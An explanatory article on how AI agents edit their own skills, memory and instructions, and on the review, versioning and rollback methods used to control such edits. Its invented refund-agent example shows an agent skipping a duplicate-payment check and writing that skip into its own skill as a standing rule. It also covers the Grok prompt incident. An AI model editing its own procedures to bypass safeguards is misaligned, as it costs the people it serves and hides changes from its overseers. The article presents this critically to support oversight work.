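# Review, versioning and rollback of skills and self-edits written by AI agents

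## What agents change about themselves, and how software changes are controlled

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as sending an email, querying a database or changing a file. Some agents also write to the files that shape their own later work. They save procedures, keep notes about their users and reword the instructions they start from. Any lasting change of this kind is a self-edit. People who run such agents have borrowed methods from software engineering to control these changes. They review each edit, keep each version of a file (versioning), and restore an earlier version when a newer one causes trouble (rollback).

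Programs that revise themselves are older than language models. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), a taxonomy of how agents change the software around their model, begins with two predecessors. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, revised its own rules of thumb. The Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Current agents revise themselves without such proofs, in response to feedback such as a successful task, a failed tool or a user's objection. Most of the research is recent. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers on skill collections that change over time, of which 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

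### What an agent can edit

A deployed model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless a person or the agent writes it down. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model has in view. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over through instruction files that people write and through "auto memory", notes that Claude writes from its user's corrections and preferences. Both load in every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of auto memory are included.

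Agents most routinely edit their skills and memory. A skill is a stored procedure. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a tool, which is a single call with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and from a plan, which is a one-time breakdown of a task that usually disappears with the session. It also distinguishes skills, which describe how to act, from memory, which records what happened. *Working with Skills*, from Nous Research, the company behind the Hermes agent, suggests that something belongs in a skill if it would go in a reference document, and in memory if it would go on a sticky note. Hermes puts memory into every session but loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it.

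Agents can also edit their standing instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects chat applications to an agent on the owner's machine. The agent's home folder, or workspace, contains a file of operating rules (AGENTS.md) and a file for persona and tone (SOUL.md). Both load in every session, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, reports in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that an agent can read, edit and extend any of its files without a compilation or deployment step.

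The last group is settings, which are values that the surrounding program reads, such as which folder the agent works in and whether it runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment). OpenClaw keeps them in a file outside the workspace, but this separation is weak by default. The workspace is only the starting directory, and the agent's file tools can reach other places on the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing. OpenClaw also provides calls that change part of the configuration, replace all of it, or update the program and restart it.

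The Northeastern group's agents used this freedom for ordinary repairs. When restarting the virtual machine removed libraries the browser needed, the agents reinstalled them and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. When their email connection crashed, they logged in again and updated their configuration at 3 a.m. without being asked.

Some of these edits are text that a model reads, and others are code that a machine runs. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* classifies edits by the role of the edited file, not its language. A script that only rearranges ready-made steps counts as text, while a change to how a step works counts as executable. People can test code directly, but they can judge a written lesson only by what the agent later does with it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "meta-level skills" for skills that act on the agent's own configuration,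 such as one for tidying up memory. A mistake in such a skill spreads to every later edit the agent makes with it.

### How one afternoon becomes a standing rule

In the open format that Agent Skills' *Specification* defines, a skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of labelled fields. Two are mandatory: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in ordinary text, in any form the writer likes. Scripts, reference documents and templates can sit in subfolders beside the file. Here is an invented example, for an agent that handles refunds in an online shop:

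```
---
name: refund-request
description: Handles refund requests for shop orders. Use when a
  customer asks for money back.
---

Procedure
1. Look up the order and the payment.
2. Run the duplicate-payment check to see whether the shop has already refunded this payment.
3. If it has not, issue the refund.
4. Tell the customer the amount and the expected date.

Pitfalls
- Orders older than 30 days need a manager's approval.
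- If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue.
```

An agent loads a skill in steps. At startup it sees only the name and description of each skill, which together take about 100 tokens (word fragments). When a request calls for a skill, such as a customer asking for a refund, the agent loads the skill's whole body. The format's recommended length for the body is under 5,000 tokens. The agent opens files in the skill's subfolders only when it needs them.

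The agent wrote the last line of the example itself, and the story of how it did so is also invented. A refund takes some days to appear on a bank statement, so a few customers ask twice, once by chat and once by email. Step 2 checks for these duplicate requests. One Tuesday afternoon the payment provider has an outage, and the check times out for three hours. Until then the agent had passed such cases to a colleague, but that afternoon the colleague has a long queue and a customer is waiting. The agent tries the check three times, then issues the refund without it. The refund happens to be correct, and the customer sends thanks. At the end of the conversation the agent adds the line to its skill.

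The provider recovers that evening, but the line stays in the skill. On ordinary days the check still times out for, say, one request in fifty. If the shop gets 200 refund requests a day, the agent now skips the check about four times a day. If one request in twenty is a repeat, and repeats time out as often as other requests, the shop pays somebody twice about once every five days. No single conversation looks wrong, because the agent followed its skill and the customer left happy.

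Real systems prompt agents to write down this sort of lesson. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes has built-in instructions to save non-trivial workflows, which in practice include those where it ran into errors or dead ends and found a way through. The house rule is "lessons, not logs", meaning that a pitfall should be a general rule plus one clause on why it holds, without dates, incident numbers or the story behind it. This keeps skills short and reusable, but it also removes the fact that a reader of the refund skill would most need, which is that the rule came out of a three-hour outage. The line in the example lacks even the clause on why, which the format doesn't require. The validation tool that accompanies the Agent Skills format checks the labelled fields and naming rules, so the refund skill passes with or without its last line.

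If the agent had skipped the check for only one customer, the shop would have risked one double payment. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a post about a review step for new skills, notes that a user can ignore a bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does future work. A bad skill takes effect again whenever its conditions recur, even in sessions with users who never saw the original episode. Its harm may also begin well after the edit, which makes the cause harder to find.

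### The cycle that a skill goes through

Li treats a library of skills as something that learns. Looking up a skill changes what the model has in view for one task, whereas editing it changes the library that all later tasks draw on. Li writes an edit as L(t+1) = T(L(t), τ, r), where the library's next state depends on its present state L(t), a trigger τ (a finished task, a failure, a timer) and a learning signal r (a reward, a written critique). In the refund case, the trigger was the end of a conversation and the signal was a successful refund, which contained no information about why the shop checks for duplicates.

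Li divides the process into eight stages, each with its own design question. Applied to the invented shop, they look like this:

| Stage | Question for the designer | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What observation justifies a change? | One afternoon of timeouts |
| Proposal | How does the evidence become an edit? | The agent drafts one line |
| Verification and admission | Which check lets the edit into the library? | None; the agent writes to the live file |
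| Storage | Where does the skill live? | In the refund-request folder |
| Retrieval | Which skills affect the next action? | Every refund request loads this one |
| Maintenance | What keeps the library correct? | Nobody revisits the line after the outage |
| Portability | What moves to other agents, or into a model's weights? | The shop copies the folder to its wholesale agent |
| Provenance | Can people trace and undo the edit? | The outage appears nowhere in the file |

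The stages need not occur in this order, and many systems implement only some of them. Other surveys divide the process differently. Jiang and colleagues use seven stages, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four: representation, acquisition, retrieval and evolution. Of the three schemes, only Li's has a separate stage for recording an edit's origin.

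Li considers the boundary between a candidate edit and an admitted one the most important. Agents easily produce plausible skills, so a library improves only if something rejects the poor ones. By default, Hermes lets its agent write skills freely, including during a background review that runs after a turn. The owner can switch on an approval gate, which holds each edit until a person accepts it. A gate also needs a suitable test. If the shop had tried out the new line on a quiet morning, the duplicate check would have answered in time, and the line would have passed the trial without ever being applied.

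Maintenance is easy to neglect because a skill can become wrong without any change to its text. According to Li, a skill can remain valid in form but work incorrectly once the tools, tasks and models around it change. The refund line, for example, was defensible as an emergency measure at three o'clock but was a mistake by evening. Li names ten operations that a system can perform on its library, including adding, refining, merging, splitting and pruning. The simplest systems only add and refine skills, so their libraries grow and old emergency measures stay in them.

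### How programmers keep changes under control

Software teams met a version of this problem decades ago, and their vocabulary now serves for agents as well. A *repository* is a folder together with its full history, which a version-control program, usually Git, stores. A *commit* is one saved step in that history: the state of the files, plus the author's name, the time and a short message about the change. A *diff* lists the lines that differ between two versions. For the refund skill it consists of a single added line, which Git marks with a plus sign:

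```
  - Orders older than 30 days need a manager's approval.
+ - If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue.
```

A *content hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always produce the same string, and in practice any change produces a different one, so people use hashes to check that a file is the one they examined. Hermes records a hash when it installs a skill from a public collection. If the local copy no longer matches the hash, someone has changed it since installation, and the update command skips it unless the owner forces a replacement. The mismatch does not show who made the change. It may have been the owner or the agent, which can modify any skill in the folder.

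Programmers usually prepare a change on a separate copy of the project, called a *branch*. In *code review*, a second person reads the diff and can ask for corrections before the change is *merged*, or brought into the main copy. A *release* is a numbered version that the team gives to its users. If a release causes problems, the team can *revert* the commit responsible. Git then makes a new commit that undoes the old one, and both remain in the history. Reverting the refund line would restore the old skill, but it would not recover money the shop had already paid out.

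These tools work on an agent's files without modification. SKILL.md and MEMORY.md are plain text, and Git stores, compares and restores them regardless of who wrote them. OpenClaw recommends a private Git repository for the workspace and sets one up for each new workspace if Git is installed. The practices around these tools depend on further assumptions, several of which are less reliable when an agent does the writing.

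Software change control relies partly on knowing who wrote a change. A programmer puzzled by a commit can look up its author and ask. When an agent makes the edit, the session that produced it is over, and the name on the commit identifies only an account. A customer's message or a web page may have shaped the edit as much as the model did, and sometimes an outsider planted that text on purpose. Li notes that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which episode or check justified the change. Shared folders make authorship even harder to trace. Hermes can read skills from a team directory, and if the agent has permission to write there, its updates change the files for everyone.

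Code reviewers also rely on a stated purpose, comparing a diff with what its author set out to do. An agent can write a commit message, and a model will supply a reason when asked, but the reason may be no more informative than the edit itself. OpenClaw's instructions for routine commits use the sample message "Update memory". A reviewer who saw only that message and the one-line diff to the refund skill might well take the edit for a sensible way to handle a slow service, and could not learn from either that the service had been down.

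Programmers also expect tests to give the same result each time, and they treat unreliable ("flaky") tests as defects to fix. Variation is normal for a language model. The same skill and request can lead to different actions on two runs, and a small rewording can change behavior more than a reviewer would expect from the diff. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that a skill works. Skills with scripts are more predictable because a script repeats its steps exactly, but Zhou and colleagues point out that scripts also need testing and dependency management, as other software does. The shop could have put the duplicate check into a script that issues a refund only after the check returns a result. An agent with permission to edit its scripts could still remove that condition, but a repeatable test would then fail.

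The last assumption is that there is a delay between writing a change and putting it to use. In a software project, an unfinished edit can sit in the repository for weeks without reaching users, because they receive changes only through releases. Most agent workspaces have no such delay. Once a skill is saved in Hermes's skills folder, new sessions can load it. In the refund example, the line the agent wrote at the end of one conversation could apply to the next customer who asked for money back.

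## Why a small edit to a prompt or skill can change behavior a lot

A reviewer can read the seven-word line in the refund skill in two seconds, but they need to know what the agent will now do differently. Git's *text diff* shows only which lines changed. A *behavioral diff* is the difference in what the agent does under two versions of a file, measured on the same tasks.

To measure a behavioral diff, a team runs the agent several times on each task under each version and counts the runs that meet some criterion, such as "issued a refund without a completed duplicate check". If E is the share of such runs, averaged over all tasks, the behavioral diff is

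ΔE = E(new) − E(old)

Before the edit, the refund agent passed timeouts to a colleague, so E(old) is 0. Suppose it now always follows the new line. On an ordinary day the check times out for one request in fifty, so E(new) is 0.02. During an outage every check times out, so E(new) is 1. The same seven-word text diff therefore produces a behavioral diff fifty times as large during an outage as on an ordinary day.

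Experiments on real skills also show that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected public SKILL.md files with their revision histories and picked out rules added by maintainers that named a command, a file path or an identifier. For each rule, a model wrote a user request that needed the rule but did not mention it. Sixteen open models then answered 300 of these requests with both versions of the skill. They followed the rule in about a quarter of answers with the old version and about two thirds with the new one.

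On four of the models, the researchers tested the rule separately from the rest of the revision. Adding only the line with the rule to the old skill produced about two thirds of the full effect, while adding enough unrelated text to match the revision's increase in length had no detectable effect. Their automatic check looks for the command or path in the answer, so a model can pass by repeating what it has just read. Stating the rule still had an effect 15 percentage points larger than only naming the command.

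The effect was smaller when agents had to act. In a sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of tasks with the old skill and 81% with the new one. On the 36 tasks where a program could check the finished work, its success rate rose only from 67% to 69%, with a wide margin of error.

### The model reads its instructions as one text

Any line in an agent's prompt can influence any of its actions, because the agent maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), the owner's instruction files, the memory notes and any loaded skills reach the model as one long text. In an ordinary program, the language limits what an edit to one function can affect, and a programmer can search for the other functions that depend on it. Wang and colleagues tested for spillover in prompts with 260 requests that concerned the edited skills but did not need the new rule. On these requests, all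 six models they tested used the rule's command or path more often after the edit, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

A single line can also change how the model ranks everything else it reads. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print` where every module used a logging library. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol add a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file also contained a 34-word sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each disagreement.

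The agents' choices matched the existing code 4.2% of the time without the sentence and 91.4% of the time with it. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. It never rewrote working code this way when the sentence was present. The edit was in the user's own file, so a reviewer comparing two versions of the project would have found no text diff.

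Xu and Wu attribute the size of the effect to training. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text that tools return, so that a command hidden in a web page cannot redirect the agent. The agent receives the instruction file as an instruction, but it receives the code as the output of a file-reading tool. The added sentence is also an instruction, and it favors the code. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't separately test the role of training.

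New lines also interact with old ones. In the refund skill, the effect of "continue" depends on step 3, which tells the agent to issue the refund if the shop has not already done so. If step 3 had allowed a refund only after the check returned a result, the new line would have contradicted it, and the outcome would have depended on which line the model followed.

The combined effect of several edits is hard to predict from the effect of each one. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered test questions in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. Some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by about 45%, far more than either change alone. Applying the two changes in reverse order could give a substantially different result.

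Adding instructions can weaken the ones already there. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied the number of requirements in a prompt from 1 to 19. Compliance with the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the list grew, and it fell more for smaller models. An agent that adds a warning to its instructions after every mistake is also adding requirements.

### The description decides when a skill loads

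An agent picks a skill by its name and description alone, so the guide *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) treats the description as the skill's trigger and recommends including the concrete terms that a relevant request would contain. Editing the description changes which tasks the skill affects. If the shop's agent broadened the skill's description from refund requests to "payment problems", the skill might also load for declined cards and disputed charges. The timeout line would then apply to those cases, even though the procedure had not changed.

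*SkillSeam* (2026) replaced clear yes-or-no triggers with bland descriptions in a collection of skills. Conflicts over which skill to load rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, and the average amount of skill text the agent loaded nearly quadrupled, from 552 to 2,061 tokens. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, or one task in 32, so a team that tracked only correct answers would have missed almost all of the change.

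The effect also depends on the other skills in the workspace. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) measures a skill's benefit when it is alone in the workspace and again when it is among other skills, and calls the difference the "routing premium". A near-zero or negative premium suggests that the skill's name and description may not distinguish it from the others. Adding a skill can therefore change how an agent uses existing skills, even if their files stay the same.

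### The model's defaults fill in what the text leaves out

Every prompt leaves things unsaid, and the model fills the gaps with behavior it learned in training. Yang and colleagues wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), then left some of them out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under some condition. A rule for what to do when a payment check times out is a conditional requirement.

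A model's default habits are less stable than its compliance with stated rules. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable text, OpenAI's GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce it between two versions released in 2024. Across all the model updates in the study, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Those models are now old, but defaults still differ between recent ones. According to *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), GPT-5.5 runs verification checks on its code without being asked, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex does so only when told to, and then it complied every time. Adding an instruction to verify would therefore change GPT-5.3-Codex's behavior much more than GPT-5.5's.

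The refund agent's habit of passing timeouts to a colleague was an unwritten default of this kind. The new line replaced that safeguard, but a text diff could not show it as deleted because it had never been in the file.

### Small effects add up over many steps

Agents work in long chains of steps, which magnify small differences. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

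- At 99% reliability per step, 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the agent completes about 61% of tasks.
- At 98%, 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it completes about 36%.

An edit that lowers this agent's per-step reliability by one percentage point makes it fail about 40% of the tasks it used to complete. On a five-step task, the same edit lowers success only from 95% to 90%, which somebody testing the new version on a few short tasks will probably not notice.

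Real agents often notice a failed step and try again, which makes the formula too pessimistic. They can also drift, doing worse on later steps than on earlier ones, which makes it too optimistic. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, asked Claude Code to begin every function it wrote with a fixed comment. Each additional function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks did not show it. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, so it needs confirmation. The formula is best used to see how much a small per-step change could matter, and a team still has to measure the actual effect.

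### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Researchers first documented this sensitivity on models that are now several generations old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the early work. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues used FormatSpread to measure how performance varied when only separators, capitalization and spacing changed, and Mizrahi and colleagues showed across 20 models and 39 tasks that rewording a prompt could change which model performed best. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst wording of a prompt reached 45 points. *Promptception* (2025) cites a 2024 result that formatting alone could shift performance by up to 40%.

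Romanou and colleagues repeated this kind of test on later models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. For each type of change they recorded the largest fall in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Rewording | Average of all four types of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
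| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The average includes a fourth type, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. On average, Opus 4.5 lost less than any open model in the study, while GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost more than several. These results are more mixed than Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that the most advanced models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. They ran each question only once, so some of the variation is random. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger scale and further training on example answers both reduced sensitivity. It also found that a slight change to a prompt could severely alter a model's internal processing even when its answer stayed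 the same.

For self-edits, how a model responds to a new rule matters more than how well it tolerates typos. Wang and colleagues found no detectable trend in the gain from an added rule across generations of the same model family. Five closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, gained 42 to 45 percentage points in single answers. Users want models to follow instructions reliably, but a model that does so will also follow a bad rule added by an edit.

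### Two prompt changes in deployed products

In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: an edit to the system prompt, a lower default for how long the model reasons, and a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic added a prompt line that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 words unless a task needed more. It wanted its new model, Opus 4.7, to be less wordy, although it also credits that wordiness with making the model smarter on hard problems. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the line shipped on April 16. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6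 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It reported that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

The effect was far more visible when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies on the social network X in July 2025. The @grok account later blamed an update to code that feeds the chatbot, in a statement that *groks instructies* reproduces in full. Starting late on July 7, the update appended an old set of eleven instructions to Grok's prompt. The underlying model had not changed. The instructions were active for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off on X.

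xAI also used ablation, and Willison (2025) quotes its result. Three of the instructions had caused the behavior. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The other two asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A reviewer might question the line about offending people, but the other two would suit almost any social media account. According to xAI, the request to match the tone led Grok to put earlier posts in a thread ahead of its own values, so that it reinforced hate speech already there.

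xAI's July statement is the company's own explanation of its failure, and it omits a related edit. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that xAI had also changed Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The ablations described in the statement may therefore not fully explain the failure. Short edits also did not change every answer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's updates had shifted Grok to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, while its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

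### Many edits change nothing measurable

Most rewording appears harmless. Wang and colleagues tested whether four models still followed a rule after revisions that changed only prose or examples and left the rule itself alone. Compliance moved by 1.7 percentage points, well inside the 8-point margin they had set in advance as negligible. McMillan's main result is similar. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, he varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule about comments, and the number of files. In some sessions he also added a contradictory instruction in another file. None of these changes had a detectable effect, though the evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files.

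Changes to a skill's description can also have little effect. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites skill descriptions for a deployed agent. Most design choices in the rewriting process changed the accuracy of skill selection by less than 0.5%, and no rewording helped where the purposes of two skills overlapped. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortened descriptions across 600 skills, tested whether each skill still loaded when it should, and restored text where it did not. Selection still worked for every skill that was not obsolete, which suggests that people can safely cut a lot of text if they check the behavior afterwards.

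These results concern changes to the context around a rule or to the wording of a description that already works, so they don't show that adding a rule is harmless. In McMillan's sessions without an instruction file, the comment that the file requested never appeared in 1,669 functions, so the request created the behavior. Wang and colleagues found that compliance rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, when a rule named a command or path that was new to the skill. When the old skill already contained the name, compliance rose by 8 points, partly because it was high to begin with. A reviewer with little time can therefore skim rewording and look closely for any line that introduces a new action or exception.

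### What a reviewer could have predicted about the refund line

The refund line adds an exception that lets the agent go on without the answer that step 2 is there to get, so a careful reviewer who read the whole skill could have predicted the direction of the change. But "continue" could mean issuing the refund, carrying on with the conversation or trying the check again, and the interpretation might vary from model to model.

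No one could have predicted the size of the effect from reading the file, because it depends on how often the check times out and how many customers ask twice, and the skill includes neither number. Xu and Wu's experiment gives little reason to expect that the agent would recognize a risky case and stop. Without the added sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file.

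A trial on 50 everyday requests would have had a 36% chance of including no timeouts and so missing the change. But the condition to test is in the line, so a reviewer could have made the check time out on purpose and run both versions on the same few requests. The reviewer would probably have seen the new version pay out unchecked where the old one called a colleague.

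## Storing skills and memory as versions that can be compared

The shop can run the old and new refund skills side by side only if it still has the old one, and some platforms would not have kept it. Gumloop, a platform for building agents, overwrote a skill's files in place at every edit, whether by a person or an agent. According to Gumloop's *Skills Don't Have Version History* (2026), last updated in April, this was a deliberate choice to keep skills simple. Owners could download a copy before an edit or turn off editing for all of an agent's skills at once. To protect only some skills, they could add an instruction to the system prompt, but the platform did not enforce it. After a bad edit, an owner without a copy could ask the agent, in the same conversation, to reconstruct the old text. That would not have helped the shop, because the refund agent added its line at the end of a conversation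 with a customer, with no employee there to ask.

A *version* is a saved state of a file, or of a whole store of files, that has an identifier and that nobody changes afterwards. The identifier lets people name the exact text an agent used on a given day, and the fixed content ensures that they retrieve that same text. A backup called `refund-old.zip` serves as a version only until someone saves another file under that name.

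### One skill or the whole store

Designers first have to choose what a version covers. KnowledgeXLab's *skill-git*, a tool for Claude, Gemini, Codex and OpenClaw, gives every skill folder its own Git repository and numbers the versions, starting at v1.0.0. An owner can return the refund skill to an earlier version without touching any other skill, and copying the folder also copies its history. OpenAI and Anthropic also version skills by folder. In OpenAI's *Versions*, each upload of a skill's files creates an immutable version, and the developer decides whether to make it the default. Anthropic gives each version an identifier that developers can use to pin it, so an agent keeps using it after newer versions appear.

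Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, stores everything an agent has learned in a single Git repository. In its *MemFS*, skills sit in a subfolder of the agent's memory, so one commit can record changes to both a skill and a note.

The difference matters when files depend on each other. Suppose the refund agent moves the rule about orders older than 30 days out of its skill and into a memory note on approvals. A week later, the owner finds a mistake in the note and restores the copy from before the move. The rule is now in neither file. With one repository for the whole store, the owner could restore both files to their state before the move. That would also discard every good edit since then, unless the owner reverted only the commit that caused the problem.

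A store can save each version in full, or save only the changes and replay them to rebuild any state. Git treats every commit as a complete state, although it compresses similar files on disk. A log of changes takes less space, but one damaged entry corrupts every state after it. For text files, the saved space is rarely worth this risk. A 3 KB skill that an agent edits ten times a day adds up to about 11 MB of full copies in a year.

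### When to save a version, and for how long

Some systems save a version at every write, including Claude's memory stores and Google's Memory Bank (described in Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*). With skill-git, the owner decides when to save a version. The agent compares the skill with its last version and proposes a new version number, and the tool saves nothing until the owner confirms.

Saving a version at every write captures every change, but it fills the history with tiny steps. If versions are saved only at chosen moments, someone has a reason to look at each change, but one version can combine several edits. If the shop commits its refund skill on Monday and Friday, Friday's diff contains Tuesday's timeout line and everything else the agent changed that week. To measure the effect of the timeout line, testers would have to construct a version that adds only that line, because no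 saved version isolates it.

In Letta's design, a new version is saved only when the agent commits its changes. The agent edits ordinary files, and its changes stay local until it commits and pushes them. Letta's coding agent periodically reminds the model to commit outstanding changes. Until then, the model can be working from text that isn't in any version.

Systems also differ in how long they keep old versions:

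| System | What one version covers | When the system saves it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumloop, April 2026 | No versions | Never | Each edit destroys the old files |
| KnowledgeXLab's skill-git | One skill folder | When the owner confirms a commit | As long as the repository |
| Letta's MemFS | The agent's whole memory, with its skills | When the agent commits | As long as the repository |
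| Claude's memory stores | One memory file | At every change | 30 days, and longer for recent versions of a file still in use |
| Google Cloud's Memory Bank | One memory | At every change, unless the developer turns this off | 365 days by default, but only 48 hours after someone deletes the memory |

Short retention is a problem for edits whose harm appears slowly. The refund line costs the shop about one double payment every five days, and an accountant might not notice the pattern until the end of the quarter. By then, a 30-day limit could have removed the last version without the line, particularly if the agent edits the file often. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* advises developers who need a longer history to export versions themselves.

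### How a Claude memory store records a change

A Claude memory store is a collection of text files that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. Suppose the shop keeps its rule about timeouts in one of these files. A series of edits might go as follows:

1. The agent adds "If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue" with its ordinary file tools. The store saves a new version with the full text, the time and the identifier of the session. A write that leaves the text unchanged does not create a version.
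2. The next morning an employee opens the file in the shop's own editing program to correct it. The store sends the program the text and its content hash.
3. While the employee is typing, another session of the agent adds a line about gift cards to the same file.
4. The program sends the correction along with the hash from step 2. The hash no longer matches the stored text, so the store rejects the update, and the program has to read the file again before retrying.

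Programmers call this method *optimistic concurrency*. Nobody locks the file, and the store checks for conflicts only when someone saves. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, an update sent without a hash skips this check, which in this example would erase the line about gift cards. Anthropic describes the check for updates made through its programming interface, but agents write through the folder. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says several agents can work on one store without overwriting each other's changes, but does not explain how the folder prevents this.

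According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, only redaction can alter a version saved in the store. Redaction removes content such as a leaked password. There is no restore command, so a developer goes back by reading the old version and writing its text into the file again. This adds another version to the history and leaves the mistaken one in place.

### Whether version control improves an agent's answers

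Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, argues that coding agents' memory belongs in the project's own repository, where commits, merges and reviews already provide guarantees that separate memory systems struggle to build. Guo makes a tool that works this way. *Lore* (2026) describes another, the Git Context Controller, which lets an agent commit, branch and merge its working notes during a task. The tool's developers reported state-of-the-art results on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

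In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) tested whether the kind of memory store matters when the agent stays the same. Their system saves each step of an agent's reasoning as a Git commit, attaches a score, and marks whether the attempt succeeded. It keeps lessons from past problems on a separate branch, which the agent searches with Git's own commands. They compared five setups: no memory, a plain text file, a vector database (which finds texts with similar meaning), a graph of linked concepts, and Git.

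In the first experiment, every store received identical lessons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, then answered 40 new questions from each of two tests, one of graduate-level science and one of mathematics. No store was reliably better than no memory. When the researchers built the stores into a full agent, Git appeared to raise the science score by 15 percentage points on 40 questions. They repeated the experiment with 98 questions before reporting the gain, and it shrank to 1 point.

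The largest test used 500 mathematics problems, another small model, and a memory of 2,000 solved problems. The model got 66.6% right without memory, 65.8% with Git, 66.8% with the text file and 68.2% with the vector database. Chance could explain these differences. Asking the model five times and taking the most common answer gave 70.0%, the only clear improvement.

The researchers then varied how closely the remembered example resembled the new problem. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no memory:

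| Remembered example | Average similarity | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem | 1.00 | +12.0 | +28.5 |
| The same problem, reworded | 0.95 | +13.5 | +22.5 |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 | −3.6 |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 | +1.0 |

Only the gains in the first two rows are larger than chance would explain. Shekar and colleagues put the threshold at a similarity of about 0.8 and conclude that the models retrieved answers rather than learning methods. The threshold is approximate because the nearest groups averaged 0.72 and 0.95.

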